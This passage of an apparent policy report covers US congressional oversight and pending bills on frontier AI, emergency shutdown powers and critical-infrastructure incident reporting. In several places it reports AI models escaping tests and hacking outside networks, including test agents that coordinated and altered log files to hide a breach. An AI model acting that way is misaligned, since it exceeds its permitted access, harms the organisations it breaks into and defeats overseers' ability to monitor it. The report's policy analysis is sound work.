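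The Senate's power over appointments has a large gap in this field. CISA has an acting director whom the Senate has not confirmed for that job. Jay Clayton's post as director of national intelligence requires Senate confirmation, but the president did not need a vote to also make him the White House's "AI czar."

### A demonstration and a long letter in May

In May, Anthropic executives showed Claude Mythos Preview to the House Homeland Security Committee in one of the first live demonstrations for Congress. Members asked whether Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon was affecting talks about the model's use at other agencies, including CISA, which reportedly lacked full access. Government Executive reported that members also discussed how such tools would affect water systems and state and local governments. The public knows about the discussion only through two people, one of them a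 committee aide, who described the session anonymously.

The committee that oversees CISA was therefore learning about the model from the company that made it. The executive branch briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee through General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA.

On May 13 Rep. Latta (2026), an Ohio Republican, and 34 other House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The signers were 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats. They pointed out that more than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos remained unpatched as of its April 7 announcement, and they made seven requests:

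1. Plan how agencies and companies will handle a flood of AI-discovered flaws.
2. Identify the software that the most other systems depend on, without publishing a target map for attackers.
3. Help infrastructure operators install patches and check that they work.
4. Decide which findings to publish and which to restrict.
5. Set up voluntary early access to new models for vetted defenders, and make sure CISA gets access too.
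6. Watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, and brief Congress when they affect infrastructure.
7. Tell Congress which legal barriers it should remove.

As part of their last request, the members asked whether the government had enough legal power if an attack was imminent, normal patching was impossible and "involuntary patching" might be necessary. Involuntary patching could mean, for example, that officials change the software on a water company's pump controllers without its consent.

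The members' letter asked Cairncross for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45, but he had no legal duty to meet either deadline. Less than three weeks later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a clearinghouse and an early-access system resembling the letter's first and fifth requests. The letter probably did not prompt these provisions, because the White House must have been drafting the order already. The order also differed from the letter on an important point, giving the clearinghouse to the Treasury although the members wanted CISA to lead the work on software flaws.

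### A hearing about CISA without anyone from CISA

The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on June 4, two days after Trump signed the order. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, praised the order but said that how CISA carried it out would be "a central oversight question" in the coming months. The transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, lists four witnesses, none of whom worked for the executive branch: a Google executive, the head of an industry group, the founder of a security company and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

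Ogles asked how CISA should get advanced tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that struggle with basic security. Sandra Joyce of Google suggested grants and said her company was still studying the order. Jack Cable, who once advised CISA and now runs Corridor, said many of these operators' problems were simple ones they could fix without a frontier model. Both answers were useful, but neither witness could tell him what CISA intended to do, how much it would cost or which hospitals would come first.

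Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked who is responsible under current law if an AI system protecting a city's water network mistakes a healthy computer for a compromised one, shuts it off and causes a failure. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said he did not know. He was also unsure what realistic recourse the community would have. A policy analyst's uncertainty does not prove that victims have no remedy, but nobody from the government was there to give a better answer.

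Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, complained about the witness list in his written statement. He argued that oversight "requires hearing directly from the executive branch officials working on this issue" and asked for hearings with CISA and other agencies soon. As a member of the minority, he could not schedule them himself. In fairness to Ogles, officials would have had little to report two days after the signing.

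That excuse no longer applied by the end of the year. The same subcommittee has scheduled another hearing for December 10, on encryption and the country's readiness for a major AI incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Not If, But When*, again lists four witnesses from outside government, including the chief executive of Dragos, which specializes in protecting industrial control systems.

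At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department acknowledged that no interagency review had preceded the restriction on Anthropic. Four House members had asked about this in a June letter, and they needed the answer to judge whether Commerce had obeyed the law.

### Letters to the Speaker and the White House

Demands for oversight grew after AI models escaped from tests over the summer. On August 3, five Democratic senators questioned the administration about its power to restrict models. A week later, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They wrote to Johnson because he and the Republican committee chairs decided which hearings took place.

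On September 16, seven House Democrats and three Republicans appealed to Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Their appeal was directed at Congress, so it was not oversight of the executive. The members called the recent escapes "warning shots" and wanted the House to advance bills that would reduce the risk of worse incidents, especially ones threatening infrastructure and banks. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

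The ten members relied heavily on an independent review of the July intrusion at Hugging Face. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) summarized their account, in which hundreds of OpenAI's test agents coordinated with one another and altered log files, and the company did not notice the breach for a week. The members took this as proof that Congress could not rely on companies to report on themselves. Johnson still promised no legislation when he welcomed the White House accord at the end of the month.

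Senator Young warned Marco Rubio in a September 24 letter that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids, as Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*. Young wanted the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, to hold recurring talks with AI developers and cybersecurity experts. He addressed Rubio, who was also secretary of state, as national security adviser, according to Targeted News Service. Senators regularly question secretaries of state in public, but presidents of both parties have resisted letting their security advisers testify. Trump and AI executives signed an accord five days after the letter, but it did not set up the regular exchange on threats that Young had proposed.

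On the same day as Young's letter, members of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to Trump as he met China's president, Xi Jinping. They urged him to seek cooperation with China on testing AI and reporting incidents, and to set clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Congress cannot conduct such negotiations itself, so a letter was close to the most that members could do without legislation.

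Two more letters followed in October. On October 6 Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that two Democratic senators had asked how much industry had influenced the testing framework. On October 13 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked Clayton and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, for stronger safety standards and more independent testing. They also asked for enough money and expertise for the Commerce Department's testing center, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The center had changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The president proposes the center's budget, but Congress approves it, so Cantwell and Rounds did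 not have to depend on the White House for the money.

### What outside investigators may tell Congress

Companies can also limit what Congress learns. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* covers a September 30 hearing where a Senate homeland security subcommittee questioned researchers and legal scholars about AI agents that break into other organizations. One witness was Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, but only because OpenAI invited it.

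*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Derek Johnson, CyberScoop, 2026) explained that such investigators may publish some findings, including those about catastrophic risks, but that nondisclosure agreements stop them from discussing others. Painter also told the senators that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor their other AI systems. A committee could subpoena the rest of METR's findings, since a private confidentiality agreement is not generally a valid reason to defy Congress.

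### The December argument over existing law

The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) was a joint hearing of two subcommittees on December 2. By then, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all carried out hacks. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed out that the country already has laws against fraud, theft and unauthorized computer access. He wanted to know where those laws were inadequate before Congress wrote new ones, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

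The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is poorly suited to these hacks. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally gained access to a computer without authorization. Under Justice Department guidance, they should be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Prosecutors could charge a criminal gang that used a model to shut down a water company's pumps, but if a model escaped from a developer's test and did the same damage, they would struggle to find a person who had intended the intrusion.

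Lawyers disagree about how far this protects developers. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, CyberScoop, 2026) collects their views. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the summer's incidents, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argues that only the first company could plausibly claim ignorance, since after several escapes developers know what their models can do.

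Kajunju's argument would work better in a civil negligence case than in a criminal one. Knowing that models sometimes escape is different from knowing, during a particular test, that a model has entered a stranger's network. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if employees had seen the intrusion and left the model running.

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving criminal intent. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist now at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, called Section 5 the main enforcement tool. He traced the escapes to human choices, since people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the runs. A developer that promised secure testing but left its networks open might therefore face a deception case. For an unfairness case, the FTC would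 have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

But the FTC would normally act after the pumps had stopped, and a first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order about future conduct, not a fine. Chilson accepted that regulators might find that current law gives developers too little reason to prevent catastrophes. For that case, he suggested a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks.

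Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to require tests before release, reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said that without broader reporting requirements, officials would have only a narrow view of attacks on private companies. Neither the hacking statute nor Section 5 gives developers a general duty to warn a water company that their model has broken into its systems.

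Burlison also objected that a regulation can take two or three years, by which time the technology may look entirely different, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). This is a good argument against writing today's safeguards into law in detail, but a much weaker one against a duty to report break-ins, which would make sense however the models worked.

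Republicans also complained that regulators were not using the powers they had, a classic subject of oversight. The FTC and the Justice Department are the agencies that could answer that complaint, but the four witnesses named in press accounts came from two advocacy groups, a think tank and a security company.

### What the midterms change in January

Democrats at the December hearing promised to investigate AI companies and seek new rules once the Congress elected in November takes office. Maxwell Frost of Florida said that developers could not call their models too powerful to control while leaving gaps in their own systems. These plans depend on Democrats having a majority in the House, because the majority party chairs every committee, holds most of its seats and decides which subpoenas to issue.

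With those powers, Democrats could call the chief executives whom Casar and his colleagues wanted to question, and would no longer need a Republican Speaker's help. A Democratic chair would decide whether to grant Thompson's request for CISA witnesses. The new majority would also decide whether to continue Republican investigations, including one into Chinese AI models that the Homeland Security Committee opened with the House's China committee. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new chairs would have to issue their own.

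The Senate runs its own committees and votes on nominees by itself, whichever party controls the House. Not every Republican would oppose closer scrutiny, either. Seven of the 26 founding members of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The caucus plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after security incidents, but caucuses cannot issue subpoenas.

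A change in congressional control would probably affect AI companies sooner than the agencies. In January, a new committee chair could demand OpenAI's internal records of the summer's escapes and expect to receive at least some of them within months. The NSA's classified threshold for reviewing new models is much harder to examine in public. The intelligence committees can ask to see it in closed session, but their members could not freely tell a utility or a hospital what they learned.

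## Bills in Congress to make frontier AI duties binding

Congress can use hearings and letters to learn how a company handled a dangerous model, but only a statute, or a rule based on one, can require the company to treat later models differently. Members of both parties have written bills that would impose binding duties on developers of the most advanced AI. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, and any not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

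### The Obernolte and Trahan bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in law and given it $100 million, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). This would have prevented a commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI without Congress.

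One part of the draft would have directly helped infrastructure operators by extending the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, now due to expire on December 11, through fiscal year 2035.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the June framework (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill reworks the June draft's provisions on frontier models and omits the extension for threat sharing. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023, and places heavier duties on bigger developers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

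| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, and report every three months on risks from internal use |
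| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed evaluator, which must report at least every six months |

A new under secretary of commerce would license the evaluators and could revoke their licenses. This would address a weakness of the September accord, which lets a company choose any evaluator. But the evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and the people who bear the risks may not receive the benefits. The developer would have to respond to the evaluator's recommendations within 14 days, though the bill has no separate penalty for rejecting them.

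The bill would also let victims of a catastrophe sue licensed evaluators only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. This protection might persuade more firms to become evaluators, but a power company could not recover the cost of wrecked equipment from an evaluator that had carelessly approved the model that caused the damage.

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Obernolte had not joined the revision, although Trahan said the two lawmakers were still talking.

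### The other proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and require developers to take part and to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Senate has not passed it. Hawley told Roll Call in September that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it."

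A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. It had not attracted enough support for a House vote by mid-September.

In early December, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act to invite comments before formally introducing a bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, had announced an outline on November 19. Also in early December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a license for each advanced model.

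Senate Majority Leader John Thune (R-South Dakota) has been working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) and Ted Cruz (R-Texas), who chairs the Commerce Committee. They had not released the text by mid-September. Around the same time, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care," a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were meeting it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The timing suggests that this was the Thune bill or something close to it.

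| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty and lead agency | Penalties and emergency powers | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; Commerce | Up to $1 million a day | Displaces laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties by size | Reports, audits and licensed evaluators; Commerce | Up to $1 million per violation per day; Commerce can suspend a model | Displaces state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
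| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Advanced models | Independent evaluation; Commerce | The government can block dangerous models | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | More than 10²⁶ operations | Government testing, including for threats to critical infrastructure; Energy | At least $1 million a day; no shutdown power | No provision |
| Lieu and Moran | Powerful frontier models | A kill switch; DHS | DHS can order a shutdown | Unconfirmed |
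| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models, before internal or outside use | Government testing and safety standards; Commerce | Developers are liable for some harm to others; Commerce can halt a model | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | A license, based on independent evaluation; Commerce | The government can refuse a license | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Senate draft reported in September | Undecided | Reasonable steps to prevent harm; Commerce | Power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

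### Which department should be in charge

Most of the proposals would put the Commerce Department in charge, which already tests models through CAISI. Trahan argued in September that her bill would put responsibility for AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it." Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold.

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without publishing its evidence, which weakens her argument. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the department to explain its decisions more often, but it would also leave a great deal to the commerce secretary, who would appoint the new under secretary without a Senate vote and could suspend a model even if the under secretary disagreed.

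Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Department of Energy makes sense for classified testing, since Biden had already given the department a role in testing models. But the department has expertise in only one infrastructure sector. DHS works with many more, so it could judge better than Commerce whether shutting off a model would hurt the companies using it for defense. However, DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has lost staff and would need to hire people who understand frontier models.

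### Whether testing comes before release

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into the computers that run power stations. The four most detailed proposals would treat it differently:

- **Hawley and Blumenthal:** The Department of Energy tests the model and gives the developer a report on its risks. The developer may then release it even if the results are alarming, because the bill sets no pass mark.
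- **FRONTIER Act (July):** The developer publishes its own risk assessment no later than the day of release. If it is one of the largest companies, a licensed evaluator also reviews its safety work, but the evaluator does not have to approve each model.
- **MONITOR Act:** Independent organizations evaluate the model, and the developer needs the government's approval to release it.
- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators working inside the company test the model before the company puts it to use, even internally. The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it.

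Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the newer proposals, partly because government staff would do the testing. They also point out that Schiff's licenses would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A statute could at least specify which standard a developer must meet and how the developer can challenge a refusal. The drawback is delay, which would also affect utilities waiting to use a new model to find flaws in their own systems.

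The escapes in the summer of 2026 showed that tests before release can come too late. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to cooperate from the start of a training run, but its ban on deployment covers only models that leave the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act also cover internal use. Developers would still need secure test environments, because a model could escape during the test meant to decide whether it is safe to use.

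The trigger of 10²⁶ operations may also become outdated, because as training methods improve, a developer can produce an equally dangerous model with less computing power. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. A test of what a model can do, like the one in Executive Order 14409, would avoid this problem, though a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until the tests were complete.

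### Who may order a shutdown

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most developed emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, a model evading control, or a model's help with certain weapons.

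If this procedure had applied to Commerce's June restriction on Claude Fable 5, Secretary Howard Lutnick would first have had to make a preliminary determination that the risk was imminent. He would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he thought there was no time and explained why in writing. His order would have stated the cause of the danger and the conditions for ending the suspension, and he would have had to send it to four congressional committees within three days.

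Anthropic would then have had 10 days to request a hearing, and Lutnick would have had to decide the case within 30 days of the request. He would have had to show Anthropic the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. The first order could have lasted at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, he would have had to make a fuller written finding and publish it with sensitive details removed. That final order would have expired after 90 days unless he made a new finding.

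These rules would have given Anthropic much more protection than it had in June, but they would not necessarily have prevented the 18-day shutdown. Courts generally could not review the first order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The secretary would not have to publish the first order, so a utility that relied on the model might learn from the news that it had lost access. But the secretary could limit a suspension to particular users, so hospitals and power companies could stay connected.

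The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used another method would be defying Congress, where presidential power is weakest under *Youngstown*. But the government justified its restriction on Anthropic by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the company's models. A future secretary could cite the same danger to argue that the new limits did not apply.

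Informal requests could also bypass the procedure. The bill would make an unauthorized restriction unenforceable and let the developer sue, but this would not help much if a company agreed to delay a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

An emergency order would also cover modified versions of a suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violators could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful offenders could go to prison for up to 10 years. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly worked with them. It could not recover copies that unrelated people had already downloaded.

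### What infrastructure operators would gain

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no provision specifically for critical infrastructure. If a model escaped and stopped a small water company's pumps, the model's developer would have to report the loss of control to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill would not require the developer or Commerce to warn the water company, and Commerce would have to limit access to the report to staff with a specific need to see it.

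The high threshold for a catastrophe could also exclude serious local damage. An intruder that shut down a utility's pumps for a day might injure nobody and cause far less than $1 billion in damage. The secretary could suspend the model only by showing that it might do something much worse, such as attack hundreds of utilities in the same way.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill addresses critical infrastructure more directly by counting any threat to its "safety or reliability" as an incident for the Department of Energy to study. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that it could include any system that disobeyed an instruction. The department would need to separate threats to the grid from harmless errors, such as an AI agent formatting a spreadsheet incorrectly. The department would send its test reports to the developers, but the bill does not require it to share them with utilities.

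The SAFE AI Act may offer operators the most practical help after an attack. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so a water company might be able to recover the cost of repairing its pumps. Liability would also give developers a reason to secure their test environments.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government stop dangerous training. He opposes a general pause but suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

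The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, officials and infrastructure operators could have too little time to prepare for what the next model can do. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI go further and require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow or how many resources they put into them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

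Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable, especially about licenses. Anthropic already employs safety researchers and lawyers who could handle an approval process, while a new company might run out of money waiting for a decision. Anthropic could also help write standards that end up favoring its own methods.

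But much of the plan would burden Anthropic itself, since it is one of the few companies that could soon build a much stronger model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also reserves its most demanding duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A newcomer that trained a frontier model would mainly have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Sacks's criticism therefore applies more to Schiff's licenses than to those tiered duties. It also applies to the voluntary accord he praised in September, under which the companies write their own standards.

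### Why Congress has not passed a bill

Most of the bills have sponsors from both parties, but Republican leaders have been reluctant to impose duties on companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson prefers that companies police themselves. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" but wanted the industry to design the rules before Congress turned some of them into law.

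Democrats have disagreed about how much to compromise. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), even though three Democrats supported it. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, later cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act imperfect but backed it because he wanted a bill that could "actually pass this Congress."

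Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been the hardest issue. Obernolte and Trahan argued that developers need one national standard, and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among those the act would affect. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake." On September 16, ARI joined consumer, family and AI safety organizations in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards that states could exceed (ARI, 2026).

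Republicans are also split on preemption. Trump administration officials want it, but Representative Chip Roy of Texas has called it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposes replacing state laws with a weak federal standard. Sponsors therefore lose some supporters whether they include preemption or remove it. Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave stronger state laws in place, which should attract Democrats but gives the White House less reason to support the bills.

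The midterm elections left little time to settle these arguments. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut." *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord the same day.

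Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The Speaker largely controls which bills get a vote. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Thune could not pass such a bill with Republican votes alone. His deputy, John Barrasso, said in September that he did not see a solution that would get a vote.

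No AI safety bill has reached Trump. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and said the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Republican leaders have little reason to make their members vote on whether to override him, so his opposition can stop a bill well before it reaches his desk.

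Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which would make votes on these proposals more likely, but Trump could still veto the bills. Sponsors could try to attach some duties to a spending or defense bill that he wanted to sign. A White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, which supporters of voluntary rules can cite as faster than legislation. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which means summer 2028 if Congress passed the act in January 2027.

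## From statute to binding rule: incident reporting, the grid and water systems

Most of the AI bills before Congress would leave important details to an agency, which would have to write rules after a bill passed. That can take years. In March 2022 Congress required infrastructure operators to report serious cyberattacks to CISA, but in November 2026 the requirement still did not apply to them because CISA's rule was waiting for White House approval. Power companies have followed binding cybersecurity standards for more than 15 years. Water companies have no comparable standards, and the EPA's attempt to check their defenses through a memorandum lasted seven months.

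### What the 2022 reporting law demands

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. More than three dozen federal reporting requirements already existed, but none gave a single agency a view of attacks across all critical infrastructure sectors.

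Congress set minimum criteria and left CISA to define which operators and incidents the law would cover. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed to cover any organization in a critical infrastructure sector if it is too big to count as a small business. It would also cover smaller organizations that meet a test for their sector, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

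Operators would have to report an incident that seriously damaged the security of their systems, endangered safety, or disrupted their business. They would also have to report unauthorized access gained through a supplier, such as a cloud company. CISA read the statute as requiring actual effects, so operators would not have to report a threatened attack that never happened, but they would have to report any ransom they paid to prevent one.

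Suppose a gang locks a private water company with 20,000 customers out of its pump controls. The company would have 72 hours to tell CISA what it knew about the systems the gang had reached, the flaws and tactics the gang had used, and the defenses in place. If the company did not report, CISA could request the information, then issue a subpoena, then ask the attorney general to enforce it in court. CIRCIA sets no fine for a late report, though lying in a report can be a crime.

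CISA could not enforce the reporting duty if a town owned the same waterworks, because Congress barred enforcement against state, local and tribal governments. Public bodies supply most Americans' drinking water, so the law is weakest in a sector that has some of the poorest defenses.

### Why the rule has taken so long

CISA's reporting rule must comply with the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress largely exempted export controls. When CISA issues the final rule, it must respond to important objections in the public comments. Opponents can then ask a court to strike the rule down on the grounds that it goes beyond the statute, skips a required step or lacks a reasoned explanation.

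| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the statute | None | President Biden signed it on March 15, 2022 |
| CISA publishes a proposal | March 15, 2024 | CISA published it on April 4, 2024 |
| The public comments | June 3, 2024, later extended by a month | Many commenters wanted a narrower rule |
| The White House reviews the final draft | Normally 90 days | The review began on October 1, 2026, and had not ended by November 10 |
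| CISA publishes the final rule | October 2025 | CISA missed the deadline |
| The rule takes effect | Usually at least 60 days after publication for a major rule | Operators have no duty under CIRCIA until then |

CISA missed the October 2025 deadline, then aimed for May 2026 and later for September. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress set no penalty for missing the deadline, and the usual remedy is a lawsuit asking a judge to order the agency to act.

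Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. Everyone else may report voluntarily, using a form that CISA made more detailed on November 9.

CISA has not released the final draft. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) advised companies they could still request meetings with the White House budget office during its review. Unlike a national trade association, a rural hospital probably can't send a lawyer to such a meeting.

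The proposal's scale explains much of the resistance. CISA estimated that it would cover 316,244 organizations, which would file 210,525 reports from 2023 to 2033. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion, an average of about $4,400 per organization over the 11 years. Industry would spend the most on reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping data and records, and less than either on filing the reports.

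The average cost is modest, but many operators would have to report the same attack to several agencies. The proposal would let an operator file once if CISA and the other agency had agreed that their requirements were similar enough. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that officials can harmonize reports only if they tie each one to a public purpose. A report meant to warn other utilities must arrive quickly, while one meant to protect investors can wait for better facts.

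Someone would also have to read the reports for them to warn anyone. CISA estimated that the government would bear $1.2 billion of the cost, but it made that estimate before it lost about a third of its staff.

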